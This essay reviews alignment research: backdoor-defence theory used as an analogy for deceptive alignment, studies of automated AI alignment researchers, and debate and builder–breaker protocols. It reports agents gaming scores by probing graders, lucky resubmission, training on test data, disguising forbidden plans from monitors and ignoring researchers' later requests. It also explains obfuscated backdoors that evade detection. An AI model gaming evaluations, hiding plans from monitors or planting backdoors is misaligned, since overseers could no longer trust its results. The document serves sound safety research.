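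The history of cryptography had made Wei Dai more pessimistic about alignment, and he asked why it had not had the same effect on Christiano. Christiano replied that theorists can usually think of attacks on real systems that the security proofs do not cover, and that these attacks succeed mainly because people give security a low priority. He also thought the analogy was imperfect, since cryptography defends against adversaries who already exist, while alignment tries to avoid creating one. But he said he might become more pessimistic if he looked closely at cases where experts' analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

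### A game with exact rules

ARC later studied a related problem in which nobody has to judge what is plausible. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a particular input, called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI cooperates while it sees signs that it is in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. They define a game for any class F of functions that answer 0 or 1 to each input:

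1. An attacker who knows the defender's strategy chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at the trigger, but the chance that it differs on an input drawn from D can be at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can examine the function in full, and has to say which pair it is.

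The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy for the defender satisfies

E over x* of [min over f* of P(defender wins)] ≥ 1 − δ, for every D and every f in F.

The attacker's own choices are worst-case, since the defender must be ready for any distribution, any original function and any valid backdoor. The trigger is average-case, because defence would be hopeless if the attacker could choose it. They could find two functions that differ on only one input, call either of them the original, and use that input as the trigger. The defender could only guess which was which. For the same reason, the attacker must choose the original function f before seeing the trigger, or they could put the backdoor in the "original" and then remove it.

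### What a defender can detect

With unlimited computing time, how well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence the defender can achieve, up to a constant factor in the last term, is

max(1/2, 1 − constant × VC(F) × ε).

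The defender can win by learning a new function from examples of the received function's behaviour and using it to predict the answer to the received input. The defender does this many times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the received function's output. Suppose ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The defender can then use about 200,000 examples for each prediction, with at most a 20 percent chance of including one on which the backdoored function differs from the original. With enough votes, the total error is provably at most about 1.5 percent. If the VC dimension were a million, the defender could no longer get close to certainty.

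Learning in this way can take exponential time. But if a class of functions can be learned quickly from examples, it also has a fast defence. The converse is false, at least when programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that no fast algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a valid backdoor and the defender wins easily. They also describe a version in which valid backdoors exist but the defender can still detect them quickly.

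Their impossibility theorem covers polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are roughly as expressive as neural networks. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that there is an efficient obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently distinguish the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

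The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and obfuscates it. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker "punctures" the key, altering it so that it works on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at the trigger. They then write in the wrong answer at the trigger and obfuscate the result. An efficient defender cannot notice the change. If the attacker had written in the right answer instead, the circuit would behave exactly like the original, so the obfuscator would hide the change. And because the right answer looks like a random bit given the punctured key, the defender could not tell whether the attacker had written in the right answer or the wrong one.

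This rules out a fast detector that works for every circuit, given only the circuit, examples of its behaviour and the input in question, but not a detector for the networks that training actually produces, or one with more information. For example, a defender with the original key could easily find the trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the key to a record of how a model was trained, which developers would have. ARC doubts that training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated circuit, but still treats obfuscation as a possible problem in practice because people already find it hard to understand how trained networks work.

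The positive results may not carry over to deceptive alignment either. A deceptive model's trigger would not be random, because the model would detect whether it was still in training. Training new models to check the original might also make them deceptive, for the same reasons. Christiano and colleagues are therefore more interested in "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function computes its output.

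Decision trees provide one clear example. A decision tree reads one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender can detect a backdoor by counting the bits read. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor can affect at most one input in a trillion. If the original tree reads *a* bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree reads *b*, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all of these bits. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(*a*+*b*) of the total, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. A random input has less than a 0.1 percent chance of needing 20 or more reads in the original tree, so the backdoored tree almost always has to read more than 20 bits of the trigger, and the defender can raise the alarm at 20.

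A similar defence for formulas built from logical gates would check whether an input gives any gate an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample, a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input. Every combination at every gate comes up at least one time in eight, so this check would miss the backdoor. The exchange follows the builder–breaker format, except that anyone can check the counterexample with algebra. The formula can be rewritten so that the backdoor becomes visible, and Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for a defence that rewrites the formula first.

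The answer also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only by labelling some of its training examples. If training on these labels teaches the model to recognize triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize them too. A rule for triggers that is too hard to learn cannot be installed this way. In experiments on four language models, attackers and defenders succeeded together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of triggers that someone has already identified, and there might be none for a deceptive AI that had not yet misbehaved.

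### If no method can pass

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, because any algorithm must go wrong under some conditions. He replies in *My research methodology* that in theoretical computer science and mathematics, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or understand clearly why they cannot. If his algorithms kept failing, he would try to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment was impossible in the worst case. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition", since it could identify the extra assumptions that any working method would need. He still counts feasibility among his biggest concerns, and admits that alignment is much less precise than the problems theorists usually work on.

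The theorem about circuits is a good example of what he hoped for. It showed that the defender would need more information or a weaker attacker, and ARC then suggested new versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations or the attacker has limited computing power. But ARC could prove the theorem only because the game had exact rules, and ARC has no comparable result for eliciting latent knowledge.

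Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He recommended doing theoretical and empirical work at the same time rather than waiting for an answer.

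## What automated researchers do when success is a score

Several teams have given AI agents alignment problems as scores to raise. The agents often raised the scores far beyond what people had managed, and some of their methods worked on data and models they had not used. The agents also found ways to raise the scores without solving the problems, including some that nobody had expected.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

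Wen and colleagues gave their agents a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. A model with half a billion parameters stands in for the people, and one with four billion stands in for the AI. The small model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the agents look for a way to train the large model on these labels so that it outperforms its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

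recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the student does after training on correct labels. If the teacher answers 60 percent of the test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that answers 75 percent correctly scores 0.75.

In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, running experiments and posting their findings to a shared forum. The agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

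Each agent began with a different, vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents without these suggestions soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). More detailed guidance was harmful. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first testing their ideas in small ones.

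Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive, but a few alien. One of these, which scored 0.75, trains the student on only half of the examples, mainly those whose labels match the labels of examples that the student represents as similar. People can still make sense of it, because a label that differs from those of similar examples is more likely to be one of the teacher's mistakes.

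Wen and colleagues tested whether the methods worked elsewhere by applying two of them to mathematics and programming, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the human baseline was about half as high. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. It relies heavily on the student's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for programs.

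A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced an improvement of half a point, which could have been noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may still be untested at this scale. They suspect they applied the 0.78 method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's initial guesses.

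An empirical fix, as defined earlier, comes with no explanation of why it should work elsewhere. People can now partly explain the method that failed on programming, which needs a student whose first guesses are fairly good. But they learned this from the failure, and it does not tell them whether the method would work with human teachers, whose mistakes may be quite unlike a small model's.

### Ten failures and their unseen tests

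The August study dealt with failures that people can already observe in chatbots. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the paper version of that study, define each failure as a specific behaviour. For each one, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five tests, and the researchers kept back another test that the agents never saw:

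| Failure | What the model does | What is different in the unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | The user pushes back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | A new kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in its data | The model is an agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | New games from the same collection |
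| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | The model checks summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | A different privacy regulation |
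| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal | Choices in a text adventure |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Five agents worked on each failure, sharing their results. Before each half-hour training run, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and why it might work. A monitor, also a Claude model, then checked the code against the rules and the paper.

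In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the unseen test. The researchers then used top-ranked methods to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the improvements held.

They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The researchers had already used the unseen tests to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so the Petri results are the cleanest evidence.

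These results are good evidence that the agents did more than fit a few benchmarks. A method that only taught a model to recognize the form of certain questions would be unlikely to help in all of new datasets, freely invented conversations and larger models. A cheap method with this record would be valuable to a developer about to release a chatbot that flatters its users.

In a further trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. But in this trial the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

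### How much the agents needed people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, each of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours.

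Anthropic illustrates the difference with deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. These figures compare the winners of long searches with the average of six proposals that people could not test or revise. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only about 20 percent. Chen and colleagues add that the winning score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it probably overstates how good the method is. The best human idea for deception was also similar to the best agent method. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

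The researchers then compared 30 new runs started from human ideas with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts and the scores were no higher. All of these agents had begun by reading a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people. The experiment therefore shows only that one more human idea did not help, not that the agents could do without human ideas.

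Human guidance made more difference in an experiment at Meta. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent to create benchmarks that were difficult but still valid and useful. Working alone, the agent produced one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. Given a one-sentence instruction to build a benchmark about whether scientists' replies answer their reviewers' criticisms, it produced one on which Opus 5 scored 83. When the agent was given a detailed specification and a selection of sources, the score fell to 66.

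The comparison is rough because the agent chose a different subject when working alone and the researchers ran that condition only once. The two studies are still compatible, because Chen and colleagues had chosen and checked the benchmarks before their agents started, and Li and colleagues found human direction useful for that kind of preparation.

### Ways to raise the score

Wen and colleagues found several tricks in their agents' work. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so the student could choose that answer and ignore its teacher. In programming, the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, but agents ran the programs instead. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to write correct ones.

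Agents used the scoring program to find hidden answers. On a test of yes-or-no questions, an agent can submit its answers, change one and submit again, and the change in score shows which answer is right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting the number of submissions prevented this only if the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they caught a trick.

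Chen and colleagues could draw on this experience when they designed their rules. Their monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

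The true rate could be higher, since these are only the cases the monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of them, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

A score can also reward the wrong thing when no agent breaks a rule. In one week-long run, agents tried to make a model with 32 billion parameters safer in ten respects at once. Chen and colleagues knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safe, so they had added a check for models that refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring model, at 48, failed this check, and the best model that passed scored 22. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 failed for this reason. The check could not have protected the researchers against a side effect they had not thought of.

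Other experiments outside alignment research have found similar behaviour. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank and colleagues gave agents ten hours to improve a small model's score on a benchmark. Some agents trained the model on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that somebody had already tuned, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) recounts. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for cheating and gave cheaters the untrained model's score.

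The way developers train agents may be part of the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and finds substantially more gaming in the one trained with reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to earn rewards. One pair of models is limited evidence, but developers also train many of the strongest agents this way.

### Runs that mislead their readers

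Even a careful reader of the agents' logs can get the wrong impression. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact describes three runs, each with four to six Claude agents working on one task for up to about 16 hours. The agents submitted a couple of hundred findings, which were ranked on a leaderboard by a score that the agents were not supposed to optimize directly. The researchers also "checked in" on the agents by copying a conversation partway through a run and asking the copy what its goal was.

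In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it incoherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started to optimize the hidden score. A third had decided that the differences between the best scores were mostly noise, and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping one would score higher by chance.

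Resubmission can raise a score because the leaderboard keeps only the highest one. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed, the best of ten identical submissions averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The agent was open about this when asked, and said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

This behaviour dominated the third run. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, and AI judges scored the drafts. The agents discovered that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, and they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

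The researchers asked the agents to try something new, then changed how the score was calculated, and finally gave them a human-written draft. Each time, the agents soon went back to resubmitting. They prioritized their original instructions to maximize the score over the later requests.

A second attempt at this task, with a different Claude model and no interventions, went similarly. But the researcher who dismissed it as worthless was also wrong. One agent lost its memory of the competition when it restarted, then began collecting and analysing posts from an online forum. It stopped when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

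In the second run, the agents had to plant a backdoor in a model that would survive further training. This run was the most successful because its score turned out to be useless. The agents' first methods already got top marks, so they devised harder tests for themselves and improved their methods until random further training no longer removed the backdoor. Agents in a repeat run did the same. In effect, they played the breaker against their own methods without being asked. The backdoor has still only been shown to survive particular attacks, and another kind of training might remove it.

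Three tasks are too few to show how common any of this is. The team also suspects that telling agents which conclusion to argue for in the third run may have encouraged them to cheat. One check-in question, about whether an agent would behave differently without competition, may have suggested the answer. The record of repeated submissions is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what the agents say about themselves.

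### The limits of an unseen test

Researchers usually check for shortcuts by trying a method on data from a different source. This exposes a shortcut only if it stops working on the new data. Wen and colleagues ran this check, and some shortcuts passed. Their mathematics tests used problems from a different competition, but a shortcut that worked on the original problems also worked on the new ones.

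Chen and colleagues found that an agent's methods generalized poorly when it had only one benchmark to improve. One team closed 71 percent of the gap on a test of prompt injection, but only 2 percent on a second test of the same failure, and did worse than the untrained model on a third. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had similar trouble. The main study therefore succeeded partly because people chose several suitably different tests, and Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict which tests will produce methods that generalize.

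The unseen tests were also narrower than the names of the failures suggest. Lying under pressure and lying when told to are both deception, but Chen and colleagues treat them as different mechanisms, and a fix for one may not help with the other. They deliberately chose unseen tests that involved the same mechanism as the tests the agents worked on. This fairly tested whether a fix applied to new situations of the same kind, but it could not show that the model had become less deceptive in general.

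On deception, the audit results were also less impressive than the benchmark scores. The reported method closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the average Petri rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to the safest rating of 1. A method from the middle of the ranking did just as well in the audit. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86 percent of the way to 1. The benchmark and Petri scales need not match exactly, but someone who saw only the benchmark scores would not have known how much the audit results would differ.

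For all ten failures, training also made the models worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Every agent had to write an explanation of its method. The winning method for deception trains a model on pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The agent argued that the model would then have to respond to whether the statement was true, and not just to the presence of suspicious text. That argument is a reason, beyond the empirical results, to expect the method to work elsewhere.

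But nobody had to show that the explanation was right. The monitor only checked that the paper matched the code, and the method would have won with a poor explanation and the same score. The false statements in the training data were about capitals, chemical symbols, currencies, languages and continents, all of which people can look up. So the result would not rule out the critic's earlier story, in which a model is truthful only where people can check.

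### Problems left out

Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). They also exclude failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and they did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, and half-hour training runs followed by short tests would find these slowly, if at all.

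On Anthropic's blog, Chen and colleagues called their benchmarks objective, but they left that word out of the same passage in the paper. The paper's wording is more accurate because some of the benchmarks use an AI model to grade answers.

Wen and colleagues' problem is a stand-in for scalable oversight. They could score the agents only because they had the correct answers and could hide them. Anthropic calls the problem unusually well suited to automation and says most alignment problems "aren't nearly as neat". It hopes better ways of learning from weak supervisors could eventually help train agents to evaluate less tidy research.

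There is a good argument for doing as much scored work as possible in the meantime. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes a large public benchmark of safety research tasks, so that AI companies would compete to build the best safety researcher. Agents could take over the tasks with a clear measure of success, leaving people more time to decide what to measure and to interpret surprising results. The benchmark might also reveal models that deliberately do poor safety research, as OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing.

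But frmsaul also lists problems that are hard to turn into a score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Chen and colleagues could test their methods on models several times larger because those models already existed. Nobody can yet run the same test on the systems Christiano was worried about.

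## Writing the game as a task for AI agents

ARC's researchers could play the builder–breaker game with loose rules because they largely agreed on which moves were fair. Agents that work unattended would need written rules. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which automated researchers play ARC's game about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and Chen and colleagues left the problem out of their study because they considered it too hard to supervise. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models attack mathematical conjectures or criticize each other's answers in front of a judge.

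### The rules in writing

A simple version of the task could look like this:

```
given: problem, allowed assumptions, budget
record = empty
method = builder proposes a method

while budget remains:
    case = breaker describes a situation, or passes
    if breaker passes:
        if method is detailed enough to program:
            return method and record
        method = builder adds detail
        continue
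    good   = builder describes the result the method should give
    bad    = breaker describes a result it might give instead
    reply  = builder questions the case, or argues for the good result
    ruling = judge decides whether the case stands
    add method, case, good, bad, reply and ruling to record
    if the case stands:
        method = builder proposes a new method

return record, with no method accepted
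```

The problem statement must spell out what ARC's players already understood, such as what makes an answer a clear failure, how much overhead a method may add, and which facts about the world the builder may assume. The breaker can describe cases, fill in details when the builder asks for them, or pass. The builder can question a case but can change the method only by submitting a new version.

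Without that last rule, a method that seemed to survive five cases might be five different methods that each survived one. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) has a similar rule for its referee agents, which decide whether a mathematical conjecture is worth a researcher's time. If changing a conjecture would help, the referee must record the objection and write out the revised version rather than quietly repair it.

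The record lets the builder check each new method against all the old cases, as entrants had to do in ARC's contest. It should also contain the judge's reasons, so that anyone who disagrees with one ruling can find the later rulings that relied on it.

The judge needs a rule for deciding who wins when neither side can settle an argument. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Shah asked how compelling a failure story had to be, and Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". The referee agents apply a similar presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the conjecture. This suits a worst-case criterion, but it gives the breaker a large advantage, and a careless judge would accept almost any story.

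The game also has to stop when neither side is winning. *OEIS Open* (2026), in which agents try to prove or disprove conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, usually stops an agent once it has spent $50 on a conjecture. The referee agents are limited to $3.50 and 60 steps. In the pseudocode above, a builder cannot win by prolonging the argument until the budget runs out.

### A round about an experiment

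Suppose the builder proposes that the AI should suggest an experiment, such as weighing the diamond, whenever people are unsure what happened in the vault. People would run the experiment and train the reporter on the result, without having to understand how anyone might have tampered with the camera.

The breaker can take a case from ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* in which the tampering also affects the sensors that record the experiment, and no sequence of actions can repair them. The builder says that an honest reporter would report the diamond missing. The breaker describes a reporter that gives the corrupted scales' reading, and notes that training would reward it. In another version, the tampering affects the equipment that carries out the experiment, so people see something quite different from what the AI proposed.

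A builder might reply that people should use the same sensors and equipment that the AI uses to act in the world. Tampering that ruined these would then seem to ruin the AI's own plans as well. This is a good reply, but it changes the method, so the judge has to rule that the case stands against the original version and start a new entry. The breaker might then suppose that the AI needs its sensors only until the theft is over. The record would now look like this:

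| Version | Method | Case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People run experiments that the AI suggests | Tampering permanently corrupts the instruments | Stands |
| 2 | The same, using the AI's own sensors and equipment | The AI no longer needs them after the theft | Undecided |

### Cheap ways to win

If the judge's rulings decide who gets the reward, each player can earn it without making progress on the problem. The easiest way for the builder to do this is to be vague. Version 2 leaves open which sensors people should use and when, so the builder could answer every case by claiming to have meant something else. To prevent this, the rules could let the breaker attack any reasonable reading of a vague method. The builder would then have to choose one reading and submit it as a new version.

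The builder could also avoid the problem by adding an assumption, for example that the AI will always need working sensors. Christiano adds assumptions only as a last resort, but an agent with a reward at stake might add them at the first difficulty. Each assumption can look harmless, but five independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely, are all true only about 59 percent of the time. The rules could penalize the builder for each assumption, though someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

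It used to be doubtful that AI models could play the breaker well. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models 324 subtly wrong programs and asked them to find an input that made each one fail. The best models did this for fewer than 9 percent of the programs, although one of them could have solved about 48 percent of the underlying problems itself.

Models now find counterexamples much more easily. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave three GPT models up to three attempts to prove or refute each one. The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84 percent of these passed a review by a fresh copy of the model that had written them. An attempt typically cost between about 40 cents and $1.71.

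In the first two attempts, the reviewing models classed about 60 percent of these counterexamples as standard examples that any specialist would try. One model refuted a conjecture with a graph that had a single point, and labelled this a "literal counterexample". Whoever posed the conjecture had probably just forgotten to exclude such a graph. The models had been instructed to read each conjecture in the spirit intended, so asking a breaker to be fair may not be enough.

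The models often also explained how to amend the conjecture so that the counterexample would no longer apply. To help the judge, the rules could require the breaker to state the smallest change that would defeat its own counterexample. If that change only corrects the wording, the judge would record a correction and give the breaker little or no reward, but if it removes the main idea of the method, the breaker deserves to win.

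Jenne and colleagues also found a reason not to reward the builder for apparent progress. The attempts that settled nothing typically contained five to eight results with proofs and read as if a solution were near, but neither their length nor their number of results predicted whether the next attempt would succeed.

Far-fetched cases are less useful than trivial ones, which at least reveal gaps in the wording. For example, a breaker could suppose that radiation from space happens to flip exactly the bits that turn an honest reporter into a human simulator. This is physically possible and would defeat every possible method, so it gives the builder nothing to work on. A judge could refer such a case to a person, who would either exclude it by assumption or take it as a sign that the problem has no worst-case solution.

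### Debate, the zero-sum version

The simplest reward scheme is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on such a game. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

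In a debate with two statements, Alice says x, Bob replies y, and the judge's verdict H on the question q is 1 if Alice wins. With perfect play, Alice wins whenever

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

This has the same form as the worst-case criterion if x is a method and y is a case. So we can see the builder–breaker game as a very short debate, as long as the judge gives the right verdict. A longer debate could help when the verdict is hard to reach, such as when the players disagree about whether a case is plausible.

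Debate and the builder–breaker game treat a change of answer differently. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob mentions an expedited service. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A builder often switches methods, because ARC was using the game to look for an answer nobody had yet, rather than to test an existing one as debate does. If a builder loses its reward whenever it abandons a method, it has a reason to keep defending a bad one.

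Zero-sum rewards can also make the breaker less useful. Suppose ten similar methods share a flaw and the breaker earns one point per win. A case that exposes the shared flaw earns only one point, because the builder will not then propose the other nine methods, while ten narrow cases that each defeat one method would earn ten.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to play both roles in a two-player game. The generator solved mathematics problems, and the critic argued against the solutions. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The generator's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

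Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and stayed high through many more training steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability probably matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because in a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

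But in early trials the critic's critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this with a limit of up to 150 words, and they think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless it is restricted. They report that critics in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues did so with spurious objections. A word limit would be harder to impose on ARC's game, where a breaker may need several paragraphs just to describe how a predictor works.

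A critic helps only if the judge uses its criticism well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, without training the models. In three pairs, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no difference. The critics in those two pairs were no better than the judges at recognizing wrong answers, and the judges tended to treat the criticism as testimony rather than check it.

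Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique produced most of the benefit and that further rebuttals had no measurable effect. I don't expect this to hold in ARC's game.

A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, but a breaker's story often becomes convincing or implausible only when the builder asks for more detail.

The choice of judge matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title, which is a reason to keep people among the judges. Another safeguard is to demand evidence. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that is about to change something first receives a list of suspicions about the action and must settle each one by observation. A single confirmed suspicion is enough to withhold the action. A judge in ARC's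 game could seldom ask for an observation, because most of the suspicions there concern AI systems that do not exist yet.

### A breaker on the builder's side

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski finds it more useful to think of the game as cooperative. Both players try to map the possible plans. The breaker is mainly responsible for making sure that nobody accepts a plan that would fail, and the builder for making sure that nobody dismisses one that would work.

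On this reading, the builder writes an argument for safety that rests on a few explicit, plausible assumptions. The breaker can show that an assumption is doubtful, or describe a situation where all the assumptions hold but the result is still bad. For example, version 2 of the experiment proposal assumes that the AI needs working sensors. A breaker could challenge this, or accept it and point out that people might choose an experiment that can't distinguish a diamond from a good fake. The builder would then have to add an assumption about the experiments, or a way of choosing them.

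Demski wants counterexamples to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator does this well because it applies whenever people teach a model through feedback. The feedback fits what they meant to teach, but it also fits an accurate model of how they give feedback. If the breaker can find only a minor technical objection, that suggests the plan is plausible and needs to be stated more exactly.

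A breaker also chooses cases to test the builder's plan, not to predict what an AI will do. Breakers often suppose that an AI will seize control of its own reward signal, but if a builder's plan relied on the AI doing so, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't. It would therefore be a mistake to use a long record of cases to estimate how dangerous AI is.

Cooperation is harder to write into the rewards. Demski imagines the players as safety researchers, who all want a plan that works. If two agents shared a reward for every method that survived, the breaker could earn it by proposing no case. A better scheme might reward the breaker for each method on the record that its case defeats, so that a case that defeats ten methods earns ten points. The builder could then inflate the breaker's score by submitting near-copies, so the judge would have to count these as one method.

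*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that is competitive but not zero-sum. One agent, which is not a language model, proposes statements about geometric surfaces, and a sceptical agent controls which examples it sees. When the first agent produces a provable statement, it gets a large reward and the sceptic gets an equal penalty. The first agent also gets a small reward for longer statements. The sceptic mainly prevents an early, trivial success from ending the game.

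The full system identified Betti numbers, which count features such as holes, significantly more often than a version whose statements did not have to be provable. This result supports using a prover more directly than it supports using a sceptic. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a partly cooperative version might be closer to how mathematicians work.

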